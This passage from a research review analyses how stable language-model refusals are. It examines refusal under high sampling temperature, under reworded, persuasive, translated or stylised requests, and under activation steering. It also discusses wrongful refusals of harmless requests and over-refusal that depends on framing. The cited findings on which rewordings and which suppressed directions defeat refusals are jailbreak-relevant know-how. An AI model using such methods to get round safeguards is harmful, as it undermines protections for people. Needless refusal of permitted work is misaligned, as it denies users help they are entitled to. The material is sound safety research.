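Yue and colleagues faced a similar problem in their work on reasoning. Their trained models fell behind the base models when both had many attempts at a problem. Low entropy alone could have explained this, because a model that repeats itself gains little from another attempt. They therefore raised a trained model's temperature until its output entropy approximately matched that of the base model at T = 0.6. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, this required a temperature of 0.9 and roughly doubled the trained model's entropy, from 0.22 to 0.47.

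The added variety helped the trained model slightly, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model. If training had only sharpened the token probabilities by a factor of 1.5, sampling the trained model at temperature 0.9 would have exactly reproduced the base model at 0.6. Yue and colleagues conclude that lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

The same design would work for refusal. An experimenter would raise an assistant's temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's, then compare how often the two refuse. If training had only sharpened the assistant's token-level distributions, it would refuse as often as the base model. If it still refused more often, training must also have favored refusal in some other way.

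The experimenter would have to match the entropy on harmless requests. In the example above, the base model refuses the harmful request 26.9% of the time, so its choice between refusing and complying has an entropy of 0.84 bits. The assistant, with its gap of 4.5, has the same entropy at T = 4.5, where it refuses 73.1% of the time. But matching on the harmful request would bring any assistant that favors refusal to 73.1%, whatever its gap, so the comparison would show only which option the assistant favors. If the sharpening were uniform, matching on harmless requests would give T = 2.5, where the assistant would refuse the harmful request 85.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the base model.

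Measuring the variety of meanings would also be better than measuring the variety of words. Karouzos and colleagues found that some post-trained models express more uniform content in more varied language, so the assistant's output could match in word-level entropy and still vary much less in meaning.

Untruncated text may turn to nonsense well before T = 2.5, and truncation removes some of the entropy that the higher temperature added. The experimenter could avoid this problem by leaving the assistant at T = 1 and lowering the base model's temperature to 0.4, where its text should be coherent. In the example, the base model would then refuse only 7.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the assistant. The experimenter could use Karan and Du's sampler to make the same comparison for sharpening that acts on whole responses. The base model's prompt would still need care, because the framing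 strongly affects how often the model refuses.

### Refusal at a temperature of 2

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (July 2026) has the broadest data on refusal at high temperatures, but it includes no base models for comparison. It tested seven models on 2,650 prompts from the public collections JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. About half of the prompts are harmful, and many of the harmless ones resemble harmful ones. Each model first responded to every prompt with greedy decoding. The prompts it refused formed its refusal cohort, and the model responded to each of them ten more times at T = 1, 1.5 and 2.

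The main measure is greedy-refusal preservation, the share of responses to those prompts that are still coherent refusals. Across the 21 combinations of model and collection, the average was 96.8% at T = 1, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2. The figures at T = 2 ranged from 83.98% to 97.87%. The next table pools the three collections for each model. Its last two columns give the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples was coherent and not a refusal:

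| Model | Preserved, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Any non-refusal in ten, T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 97.7% | 96.7% | 95.5% | 6.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 97.1% | 95.4% | 93.7% | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.4% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 97.6% | 92.2% | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.5% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 94.5% | 91.1% | 87.0% | 16.9% | 38.2% |
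| Qwen3.8 27B | 95.0% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 14.2% | 28.4% |

Even at T = 2, more than five in six refusals survive in every model. The models differ more at T = 2 than at T = 1, as one would expect if they have different gaps that don't show at ordinary temperatures. But the largest model has the lowest survival rate at T = 2, and some of its decline comes from nonsense output. On WildJailbreak, the detector for degenerate text flagged about 7% of that model's samples.

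The failures cluster on certain prompts, as Qwen2.5's did at T = 1. If each response had an independent 91.9% chance of being preserved, 57% of prompts would lose at least one refusal in ten samples, far more than the observed 14.5% to 38.2%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the clustering because the 91.9% figure counts degenerate text as a failure, while the last two columns of the table exclude it.

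Qwen2.5 allows a fairer comparison. At T = 2, 6.2% of its samples on harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals. If these had been equally likely on every prompt, 47% of the prompts would have produced at least one, but at most 27% did.

### How much entropy the test restored

T = 2 is below the 2.5 that corrected the calibration of Anthropic's early assistants, and truncation reduced the entropy further by limiting the Qwen models to the 20 most probable tokens at each step and the Gemma models to the top 64. Most of these models also used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95. If top-p is applied after the temperature, refusal is certain at T = 2 in any two-way choice that favors it by a gap above 5.9.

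Llama used a different truncation method, p-less sampling. Its refusals were the steadiest of the seven models at T = 1 and the fourth steadiest at T = 2, a change that may be due to the sampler as much as the model. The experiment shows that refusals mostly survive a substantial increase in randomness, but it does not show that they survive when a model's outputs are as varied as its base model's.

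Raising the temperature changed how Qwen2.5 refused much more than how often it refused. On harmful prompts, standard openings such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" fell from 72.5% of samples at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, while refusals of all kinds fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. The model often declined in other ways instead, for example by saying that breaking into a house is illegal and unethical. This counts against the idea that the refusals depend on one memorized sentence. However, a broad trained pattern could have the same effect if the training data contained many kinds of refusal.

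The labels for these less conventional refusals are also the least certain. Three classifier models voted on each response, and three of the paper's authors checked 50 of the votes by hand. The human majority agreed with the panel on 45 and rejected five of the 25 responses that the panel had labeled refusals. Responses that had no familiar refusal phrase and counted as refusals only because of the panel's vote rose from 6.5% of samples at T = 1 to 18.5% at T = 2. The true decline in refusals could therefore be larger than reported.

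### Harmful and harmless prompts

The refusal cohorts include harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. These make up from 8% of the cohort (Gemma 4 12B) to 17% (Gemma 4 E2B), based on the cohort sizes and each model's greedy refusal rate on harmful prompts. When one of these refusals disappears at a high temperature, the model has improved. Gemma 4 E4B answered 71.0% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts with greedy decoding and 76.6% at T = 2.

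Qwen2.5's refusals were noticeably more stable on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Its cohort has 1,019 harmful prompts and 88 harmless ones. At T = 1, it preserved 95.6% of its refusals on the harmful prompts, and its average over the whole cohort implies about 81% on the harmless ones. At T = 2, the corresponding figures are 92.5% and a little over 70%.

A value-based explanation and a trained response pattern both predict this difference, as they did for Larsen's self-harm and copyright requests. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that post-training makes a model equally rigid about everything. But sharpening could still explain it if the base model was already less inclined to refuse the harmless prompts.

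The same counts give a rough check on calibration if the labels are treated as correct. At T = 1, Qwen2.5 refused in 94.5% of samples from its cohort, and 92.1% of the cohort's prompts were harmful, an excess of 2.4 points. The excess was 6.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.4 for Gemma 4 E2B, the largest of the seven. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, so they are lower limits on the calibration error. They also depend on the share of harmful prompts in the tests. In ordinary use, where few requests are harmful, a larger share of refusals would be mistaken, and the same refusal rates would be more overconfident.

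Sampling can also create refusals. Gemma 4 E2B refused 83.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts with greedy decoding and 85.1% at T = 2, even though it lost about 5.5% of its greedy refusals. It must therefore have refused some prompts at T = 2 that it had answered with greedy decoding. Preservation measures only losses, so it leaves out these new refusals, which the overall refusal rate includes.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* is named after a method for reducing these losses. The software begins a greedy response and checks its opening against a list of the model's usual refusal phrases. If the response keeps matching, the user receives the greedy refusal. Otherwise, the software discards the greedy response and samples a new one at the high temperature. The method raised average preservation at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%, and lowered the share of prompts with a coherent non-refusal in ten samples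 to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

The remedy makes refusals almost independent of temperature without changing anything inside the model. It preserves mistaken and justified refusals equally. In a commercial product, it could flatten the curve of refusal rate against temperature, as a separate classifier can.

### Restoring variety with a prompt

Prompting can also restore variety without raising the temperature. *Verbalized Sampling*, which proposed the typicality bias, asks a model to write several possible responses with a probability for each, and reports that this increases variety without sacrificing safety. If a model still refuses under such a prompt, a simple shortage of alternatives is probably not the reason, because the prompt asks for them. But a model can decline the whole request before it lists any responses. A high refusal rate would then show that refusal survives a change of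 format, but it would show little about how the model behaves when its responses are varied.

The probabilities a model writes down also don't reliably predict what it will do, as GPT-4o's failure to sample a 70/30 split showed. Liu and colleagues compared written probabilities with behavior on questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with three models answering as members of particular national groups. On 37% of the questions, the answer a model gave the highest written percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose. A model that wrote "95% refuse, 5% comply" might therefore comply far more than 5% of the time.

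## Refusal when the request is reworded

A temperature sweep tests a refusal only for the exact wording the experimenter chose, because the prompt determines the distribution and temperature only changes how the model samples from it. Rewording the request produces a new distribution, in which the log-odds gap between refusing and complying may be larger, smaller or reversed.

Suppose two models refuse the same request, each with a gap of 6. Across several paraphrases, the first model's gap stays between 5 and 7, while the second's ranges from −2 to 12. Their temperature curves on the original wording are identical, but the second model complies 88% of the time with the paraphrase where its gap is −2.

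Sharpening can make this problem worse. A base model with gaps of 1 and −1 on two wordings of a request refuses them 73% and 27% of the time. Multiplying both gaps by 6 changes the refusal rates to 99.75% and 0.25%. The model now looks steadier in a temperature test, because repeated samples of either wording almost always agree. But it looks less steady in a rewording test, because it almost always refuses one wording and not the other.

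Rewording a request can help show whether a refusal comes from the model's values or from a trained response pattern. A refusal based on values should persist under any paraphrase that keeps the meaning, while a trained pattern should depend on the request's words and style.

### Harmful requests in other words

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *SORRY-Bench*. They rewrote 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, technical vocabulary, persuasion, translation and ciphers, and tested eight models on them. The share of instructions that models carried out rose by 8 to 19 percentage points with technical terms. Turning the instructions into questions lowered it in six of the models, by up to 13 points.

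Sampling mattered less than rewording on the same benchmark. Switching from T = 0.7 to greedy decoding changed the share by at most 5 points in six models. For Gemma 7B, the change was 3 points, compared with 12 for misspellings and 17 for technical terms. These are averages, so the changes on individual requests could be larger.

Persuasion had the largest effect. GPT-4o carried out 30% of the plain instructions and 95% of those rewritten with the most effective persuasion technique. But persuasive rewrites add arguments and claims, so they change more than the wording. The cipher results are also hard to interpret, because most models could not read the ciphers and Xie and colleagues counted nonsense replies as refusals.

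Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, kept the meaning constant more carefully. They gave five models 370 harmful requests at T = 0, each in its original form and four others: a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mix of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. The average refusal rate was between 75% and 82% for all five forms. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, only one showed a significant increase in unsafe answers, though the tests had limited power.

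Refusals of individual requests were much less stable. For 15% to 18% of requests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini refused some forms but not others. The figure was 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To check for noise, Zhou and colleagues repeated the original wording five times at T = 0 with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but no answer from either model changed between safe and unsafe, so the wording probably caused the contradictions. Because there is almost no sampling noise at T = 0, this check can't show that wording matters more than sampling at ordinary temperatures. As a rough comparison, five samples from smaller models at T = 1 gave conflicting labels on 12% to 24% of Larsen's prompts.

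Changes in meaning don't seem to be the main cause of the contradictions. A judge model classified 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures as keeping the original intent, along with 82% of the indirect questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original wording and to 27.8% in at least one form. Excluding the forms that had lost the original intent lowered the second figure only to 25.9%.

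If the five forms had failed independently, 26% to 58% of requests would have drawn at least one unsafe answer, depending on the model. The observed range was 12% to 28%, so failures cluster on certain requests, as they do under repeated sampling. Rewording would produce this pattern if it shifted every gap somewhat but the shift mattered only where the gap was small. People trying to get past refusals have found that varying the input matters more than raising the temperature.

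### Wrongful refusals of harmless requests

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested whether models respond inconsistently when harmless requests are reworded. They took 2,000 seed prompts from three collections of requests that look riskier than they are and generated five paraphrases of each, producing a set of about 10,000 prompts called ParaGuard. They ran nine models on it at T = 0, so contradictions come from the wording and not from random sampling. Because the prompts are harmless, the study shows how consistent wrongful refusals are but doesn't test refusals of harmful requests.

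The measure starts from each refused prompt r and finds the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning. It then scores the difference between r and each accepted prompt a:

CS(a, r) = 0.4·drift + 0.1·probability shift + 0.5·perplexity contrast

Drift is the average distance between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens. The probability shift compares the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens, and the perplexity contrast compares how unpredictable each prompt as a whole is for the model. A prompt's confusion index is the average over its five neighbors. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

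| Model | Wrongly refused | Average index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

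Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B wrongly refuse equally often, but their confusion rates differ a hundredfold. The threshold exaggerates this difference because the average indexes are 0.737 and 0.670, and the threshold is just above 0.737.

The comparison also doesn't ensure that the prompts have the same meaning. A paraphrase's embedding needed a cosine similarity of only 0.60 (out of a maximum of 1) with the seed's, so some paraphrases may ask for something different. The five neighbors can come from any accepted prompts, including paraphrases of other seeds. The score rises as the tokens of two prompts diverge, so a high score may mean that the model treated two different requests differently. Counting the seeds for which a model refused some paraphrases and complied with others would give a clearer result.

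Anonto and colleagues conclude that refusals are more coherent near risky wording. The confusion rate was 28% in one group of risky-looking prompts and 59% in a group of low-risk ones, but it was only 27% in another low-risk group. Lexical overlap with the seeds seems to explain the difference better than risk does, since overlap was low in both groups with low confusion rates and high in the groups with high rates.

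Wording had a much plainer effect in Ibrahim and Zaki's *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026). They asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other services in American cities, using nine phrasings and three repeats of each. The model never refused when given one of the phrasings that asked for a list. When asked for advice about doctors or nursing homes, such as which doctor to pick for a family member, it refused 64% to 84% of the time.

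A model might reasonably decline because it lacks reliable information about local doctors, but that reason applies equally to a request for a list. Only 4% of the doctors the model named matched a clinician in the right city. The refusals depended more on how the question was framed than on whether the reason for refusing applied.

### Changing a single word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much refusal depends on individual words. They tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters and drew ten responses per prompt at T = 1. For each prompt, they used the model's internal activations to find the word that contributed most to refusal. Another model then proposed synonyms without harmful associations. No such synonym existed for about a quarter of the harmful prompts in the main set.

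The table shows how many percentage points refusal dropped for each of the five sizes of Qwen3.5. The last column covers the contrast prompts from XSTest, which are harmful requests worded much like the harmless ones in the same test.

| Parameters | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmful contrast prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| 2 billion | 24.6 | 19.5 | 17.8 |
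| 4 billion | 27.8 | 11.4 | 24.2 |
| 9 billion | 23.2 | 9.1 | 21.4 |
| 27 billion | 28.7 | 7.6 | 24.2 |

On the main set of harmful prompts, the effect shrinks steadily from the 2-billion-parameter model upward, but not on the contrast prompts or the harmless ones. As a control, replacing an unimportant word in the harmless prompts lowered refusal by only 1 to 5 points across the eight models.

The decline on harmful prompts could occur even if larger models depend on wording as much as smaller ones do, because larger models may have larger gaps on plainly harmful requests. If a synonym lowers the gap by 2, the refusal rate falls from 88% to 50% when the gap starts at 2, but only from 99.75% to 98.2% when it starts at 6. Larger gaps would therefore make sensitivity to wording harder to see, just as they do with sensitivity to temperature.

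Some of the substitutions changed the request itself. Two judge models not used for the rewriting accepted only 58% and 71% of the harmful rewrites as the same request. Refusal fell by 1 to 10 points on the rewrites that both accepted, compared with 8 to 23 points on all rewrites. A value-based refusal should weaken when a rewrite softens the request, so only the smaller drops are clear evidence against value-based refusal. On harmless prompts, a drop of 5 to 20 points remained when only accepted rewrites were counted.

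The drop in refusals also came with only a small rise in harmful responses. In Llama 3.2 3B, refusals of harmful prompts fell by 23 points, while the share of harmful responses rose by 4. The study counts only explicit statements of refusal, so a harmless answer that doesn't state a refusal counts as not refusing.

Adding words had larger effects. Zhang and colleagues appended an unrelated harm-related word to 130 harmful prompts that the models had mostly answered. The refusal rate rose by 10 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model and by 49 in the largest, even though the largest, when asked in a separate chat, could nearly always identify the word that didn't belong. This looks like a reaction to keywords, but misreading may explain part of it. In a related test on harmless prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of its refusals.

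Adding style words such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to harmful prompts had the opposite effect, lowering the same model's refusal rate by an average of 18.6 points relative to neutral words. Words suggesting an educational or professional purpose did not lower it. Purpose is usually more relevant to harm than style is, so this result favors a trained response pattern, although a whimsical answer may be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

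However, the models do not react to keywords alone. Their internal activations separated XSTest's harmless prompts from its harmful ones almost perfectly, even though many prompts of both kinds contain the word "kill".

### Dividing the variance between wording and sampling

Let p_iw be the probability that a model refuses wording w of request i, and let p̄_i be its average over the wordings of that request. If a refusal counts as 1 and any other response as 0, the variance of the outcome has three parts:

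Var(Y) = Var_i(p̄_i) + E_i[Var_w(p_iw)] + E_iw[p_iw(1 − p_iw)]

The first term comes from differences between requests, the second from wording and the third from sampling. Consider an invented request with four equally common wordings, whose gaps are 6, 4, 2 and −1:

| Temperature | Average refusal rate | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Wording's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 0.188 | 0 | 100% |
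| 0.5 | 77.5% | 0.144 | 0.031 | 82% |
| 1 | 78.2% | 0.090 | 0.080 | 53% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 0.049 | 0.145 | 25% |

As the temperature rises, the average refusal rate hardly changes, but more of the variance comes from sampling and less from wording. Whether wording matters more than sampling therefore depends on the temperature. At T = 0, all the variance comes from wording because there is no random sampling.

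Experimenters can estimate the sampling variance and the wording variance from pairs of responses. Two responses to the same wording disagree at a rate equal to twice the sampling variance, while two responses to independently chosen wordings disagree at twice the sum of the two variances.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such pairs for correct answers instead of refusals. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks at T = 0.7, with seven wordings per question and five samples per wording. Pairs with different wordings disagreed more often than pairs with the same wording in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 8B's correctness differed in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. By the formula, wording accounts for about 62% of the variance within a question.

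No published study seems to have applied this design to refusal at several temperatures, though doing so would be feasible. With Zhou and colleagues' 370 requests, each in five forms, taking five samples per form at each of four temperatures would produce 37,000 responses per model, about twice as many as Larsen collected.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, provides a suitable statistical model. For one model and one judge, it reduces to

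Y = μ + request + wording + temperature + request×wording + request×temperature + wording×temperature + noise

Messing treats requests and wordings as random samples from larger populations, and temperature as a quantity the experimenter sets. For refusal, the interaction between request and wording is likely to matter more than the average effect of wording. Zhou and colleagues found no form that made all the models less safe, but many requests had some form that drew an unsafe answer. A study that compared only the average effect of each form would miss these unsafe answers.

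Rewording a request is still informative when a model's refusals never vary between samples. Choi et al. (2026) make this point about models that grade text in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Repeating a fixed prompt measures only the variation from sampling, so a model that always gives the same answer appears perfectly reliable. In their simulation of such a model, varying the phrasing lowered the estimated reliability to 0.865.

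The experimenter would need to keep the judge's instructions fixed. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording only those instructions changed a model's measured rate of harmful responses by about 11 points on average.

### How much wording should matter

People's answers also depend on wording, which survey researchers have long treated as a source of measurement error. If people can hold values despite this, a model's refusal can also be based on values even if it depends somewhat on wording.

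This reply is strongest for borderline requests, where a small shift can change a reasonable person's decision. Wording can also carry relevant information. When Zhang and colleagues deleted phrases such as "without getting caught" from harmful prompts, refusal rates fell by 17 to 36 points. A person would also be less suspicious of a request without such a phrase.

The reply is weaker for plainly harmful requests. Someone who objects to poisoning people would not normally help with it just because the request mixed Chinese and English. Still, without a study that gives people the same reworded requests, it's hard to say how much of the inconsistency Zhou and colleagues measured is unusual.

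Some tendencies in models survive rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models protect a living being before an object and found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased prompts. However, these were choices between two actions, not refusals.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) bears more directly on refusal. It found that small models refused more often when the prompt claimed that the request came from a legal authority, and paraphrasing the claim did not reverse the effect. When the prompt claimed that a lawyer was asking, Llama refused 11 of 200 requests with one wording and 12 with the other, while Apertus refused 34 and 57. The refusals followed the meaning of the claim, but in the wrong direction, since a lawyer's need for information about a crime is normally a reason to help.

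A model can also be consistent without judging requests well, as it would be if it refused everything. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained safety filters to give paraphrases of a response the same score. When the training target was the paraphrases' average score, the filters changed their labels less often, partly because they had become biased toward rating everything safe, and their accuracy fell.

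## Refusal inside the network and under steering

Rewording a request tests what a refusal depends on without examining the network itself. With open models, researchers can also examine the activations, the numbers a network computes for each token before its final scores. Temperature does not change the activations for the prompt, because the software applies it only after the network has produced the scores. Researchers can also change activations directly, which is called steering, to help identify which ones affect refusal.

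### Before the first word

A language model passes text through a stack of blocks (28 in Qwen2.5-7B), each of which adds to the activations from the previous block. The final activations at the last token of the prompt determine the scores for the first token of the reply. Whatever makes a refusal the more likely opening must therefore be present in those activations before the model writes anything.

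*Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested how well a simple classifier could predict refusal from this point. For each of seven models, the classifier took a weighted sum of the activations at the last prompt token and converted it into a probability that the model would refuse under greedy decoding. After training on 1,000 requests, it had an AUROC between 0.992 and 0.996 on 500 others, so a randomly chosen refused request scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one more than 99% of the time.

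These figures are slightly inflated because the choice of which block to read was based partly on the same 500 requests. A larger problem is that half of the requests were harmful and half harmless, so a classifier that detected only harm, or words typical of harmful requests, would probably have predicted refusal well too.

Some of this information is available almost immediately. In another test, a classifier used Qwen2.5-7B's activations to distinguish ten categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. Its average AUROC was 0.903 at block 0, the network's first block, and 0.937 at block 22.

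The words of the refusal appear later in the network. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier block's activations to show which token the model would output if processing stopped there. Across 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" was the top token in none at block 18, in 14 at block 22, and in all 17 at block 23.

The paper concludes that the refusal precedes its wording. This is true of the order of tokens, since the classifier works before the model has written any. It is less clearly true of the order of blocks, because block 22 was also where Qwen2.5-7B's classifier worked best. The paper cautions that the logit lens does not identify a causal decision point.

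### Why an early decision resists temperature

If the network's activations already encode a refusal by the end of the prompt, sampling is unlikely to reverse it. The prompt's activations are the same at T = 0 and T = 2, and the network uses them to generate every token. A high temperature may select an unusual first token, but these activations still favor a refusal that continues from it.

Qwen2.5-7B's samples fit this description. 43% of them diverged early from the greedy opening at T = 2, but only about 7% of samples on the same benchmark failed to preserve the refusal. If the two figures are comparable, roughly five in six of the samples that diverged were still refusals.

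Activations do change once the sampled tokens differ. The researchers measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. One refusal-related feature in block 27 was active at 48.7% of the first four token positions at T = 1 and 41.4% at T = 2. The typical comparison feature's activity hardly changed.

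Samples that repeated the usual opening had the same activations as the greedy reply, so the feature's activity declined because more samples began differently. In samples that opened with a recognizable refusal worded differently, the feature was active at 26.3% of positions, compared with 56.1% for the usual opening. The feature seems to respond partly to the usual wording, so its decline probably overstates how much the tendency to refuse weakened.

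An early decision can explain why a refusal is stable, but not what the refusal is based on. When the tuned Gemma 3 4B answers 17 to a request for a random number, the activations that lead to this answer are just as fixed before sampling, and a classifier could presumably predict the 17 from them. A refusal might result from a representation of the harm in a request, or from a match to a word such as "bomb".

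### Shallow alignment

Earlier work emphasized the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training changes mainly the first few output tokens. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and measured how much a chat model's predictions differed from its base model's at each position k:

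D_k = KL(π_chat(·|x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(·|x, y_<k))

Here x is the request and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, D_k was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's. The measurement does not show how the two models differ while writing a refusal.

Qi and colleagues also tested base models with the opening of a refusal already supplied. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without this opening, and to 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn in pretraining that text beginning with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions. Safety training can therefore succeed by making the opening likely, because the model already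 tends to continue it as a refusal.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to do more than open with a refusal. People who write example refusals do not normally begin with a harmful answer and then change course. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects harmful openings either, because a model that nearly always starts by refusing seldom produces them.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) traces the shortcut to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to continue a text in the way it began. For example, supervised fine-tuning minimizes −log p for each token of an example refusal, where p is the token's probability. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score is p − 1, so training pushes the score up strongly when p is near 0 and hardly at all when p is near 1. Because a base model assigns low probability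 to the opening of a refusal but high probability to its continuation, most of the training signal goes to the opening.

Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the probabilities of later tokens come close to 1. When measured in two Llama base models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but did not come close to 1. Lyu and colleagues argue that a probability around 0.5 is already high, because many continuations can express the same thing. But at p = 0.5 the derivative is still half its maximum, so training should concentrate less on the first few tokens than the theorem implies.

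Qi and colleagues suggest that shallow refusals are vulnerable to random sampling, since a sample that misses the refusal opening may continue into a harmful answer. How often this happens also depends on the logit gap between refusing and complying at the first token. Suppose one model has a gap of 12, and its first token entirely determines whether it refuses. Another has a gap of only 4, but it returns to refusing 98% of the time after a compliant opening. At T = 2, the shallow model refuses 99.75% of the time and the deeper one 99.76%. A test at that temperature could not distinguish them, although the shallow model never recovers from a compliant opening.

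The samples from Qwen2.5-7B do not show which kind of model it is. Many of those that did not start with the stock phrase started with another cautious opening, so the model did not have to recover from compliance. Refusals that open with compliance are also rare under greedy decoding, where *Refusal-Gated Decoding* identified only 31 among 8,512 refusals from seven models.

### Making refusal deeper

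Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, and report that this made the models more robust, including to changes in sampling settings. Lyu and colleagues think extending refusal deeper into a reply is not enough on its own, because harmful text can redirect the reply even after a long refusal has begun. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to return to refusing from points throughout a reply, concentrating on those where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text.

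In tests that interrupted a refusal with harmful text, 3% to 6% of replies were harmful after this training, compared with 18% to 34% after training in the style of Qi and colleagues and 77% to 86% after ordinary refusal training. When the harmful text came at the start of the reply, the first two methods performed about equally well.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the refusal decision early in the output but make it explicit. Their models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", then the reply. One version of the training rewards a model when its decision matches the conversation's known label.

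On five tests in which harmful requests develop over several turns, this version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B. It also increased wrongful refusals on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3.

Ma and colleagues compared models before and after training, both using the new format. The per-token KL divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then fell, so training no longer acted mainly on the first few tokens. Leaving out the decision reduced safety much more than leaving out the assessment.

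This makes the model resemble the two-outcome case, since one word largely determines what follows. The stability of its refusals across temperatures would then depend mainly on the log-odds gap at that word. The reward depends only on the decision, so a model can receive it for a correct decision even if its assessment is poor.

### The refusal direction

Steering gives more direct evidence about what controls refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a refusal direction. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Suppressing it made them much less likely to refuse harmful ones, while their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

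With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The steering may have made the network represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the model then generated a typical reason. The paper leaves both possibilities open, noting that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger".

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found separate features for harm and refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they suppressed the harm features, the refusal features later in the network weakened. The suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for randomly chosen features.

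In these two models, refusal partly depends on a representation of harm, as a value-based explanation requires. But the harm features often correspond to the particular tokens that activate them, which would also happen if the models were reacting to keywords. The autoencoders learned their features from the base models, so the representation of harm probably existed before post-training, which may mainly have connected it to refusal.

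### Refusals for other reasons

Models also decline requests because they lack the information to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a request the model could not answer, one it should not answer, and an acceptable version of each. For example, a model might be asked for the phone number of a fictional person or of a real person whose privacy is at stake.

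Son and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each reason in standard and specially tuned versions of three model families. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Unrelated directions in spaces this large usually have a similarity near zero, so the two overlap substantially.

They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction midway between the two. This adds no evidence, because it follows from the cosine similarity between the two directions. If two unit vectors have cosine similarity c, each has a projection of √((1 + c)/2) onto the direction midway between them, which gives 0.92 for a similarity of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

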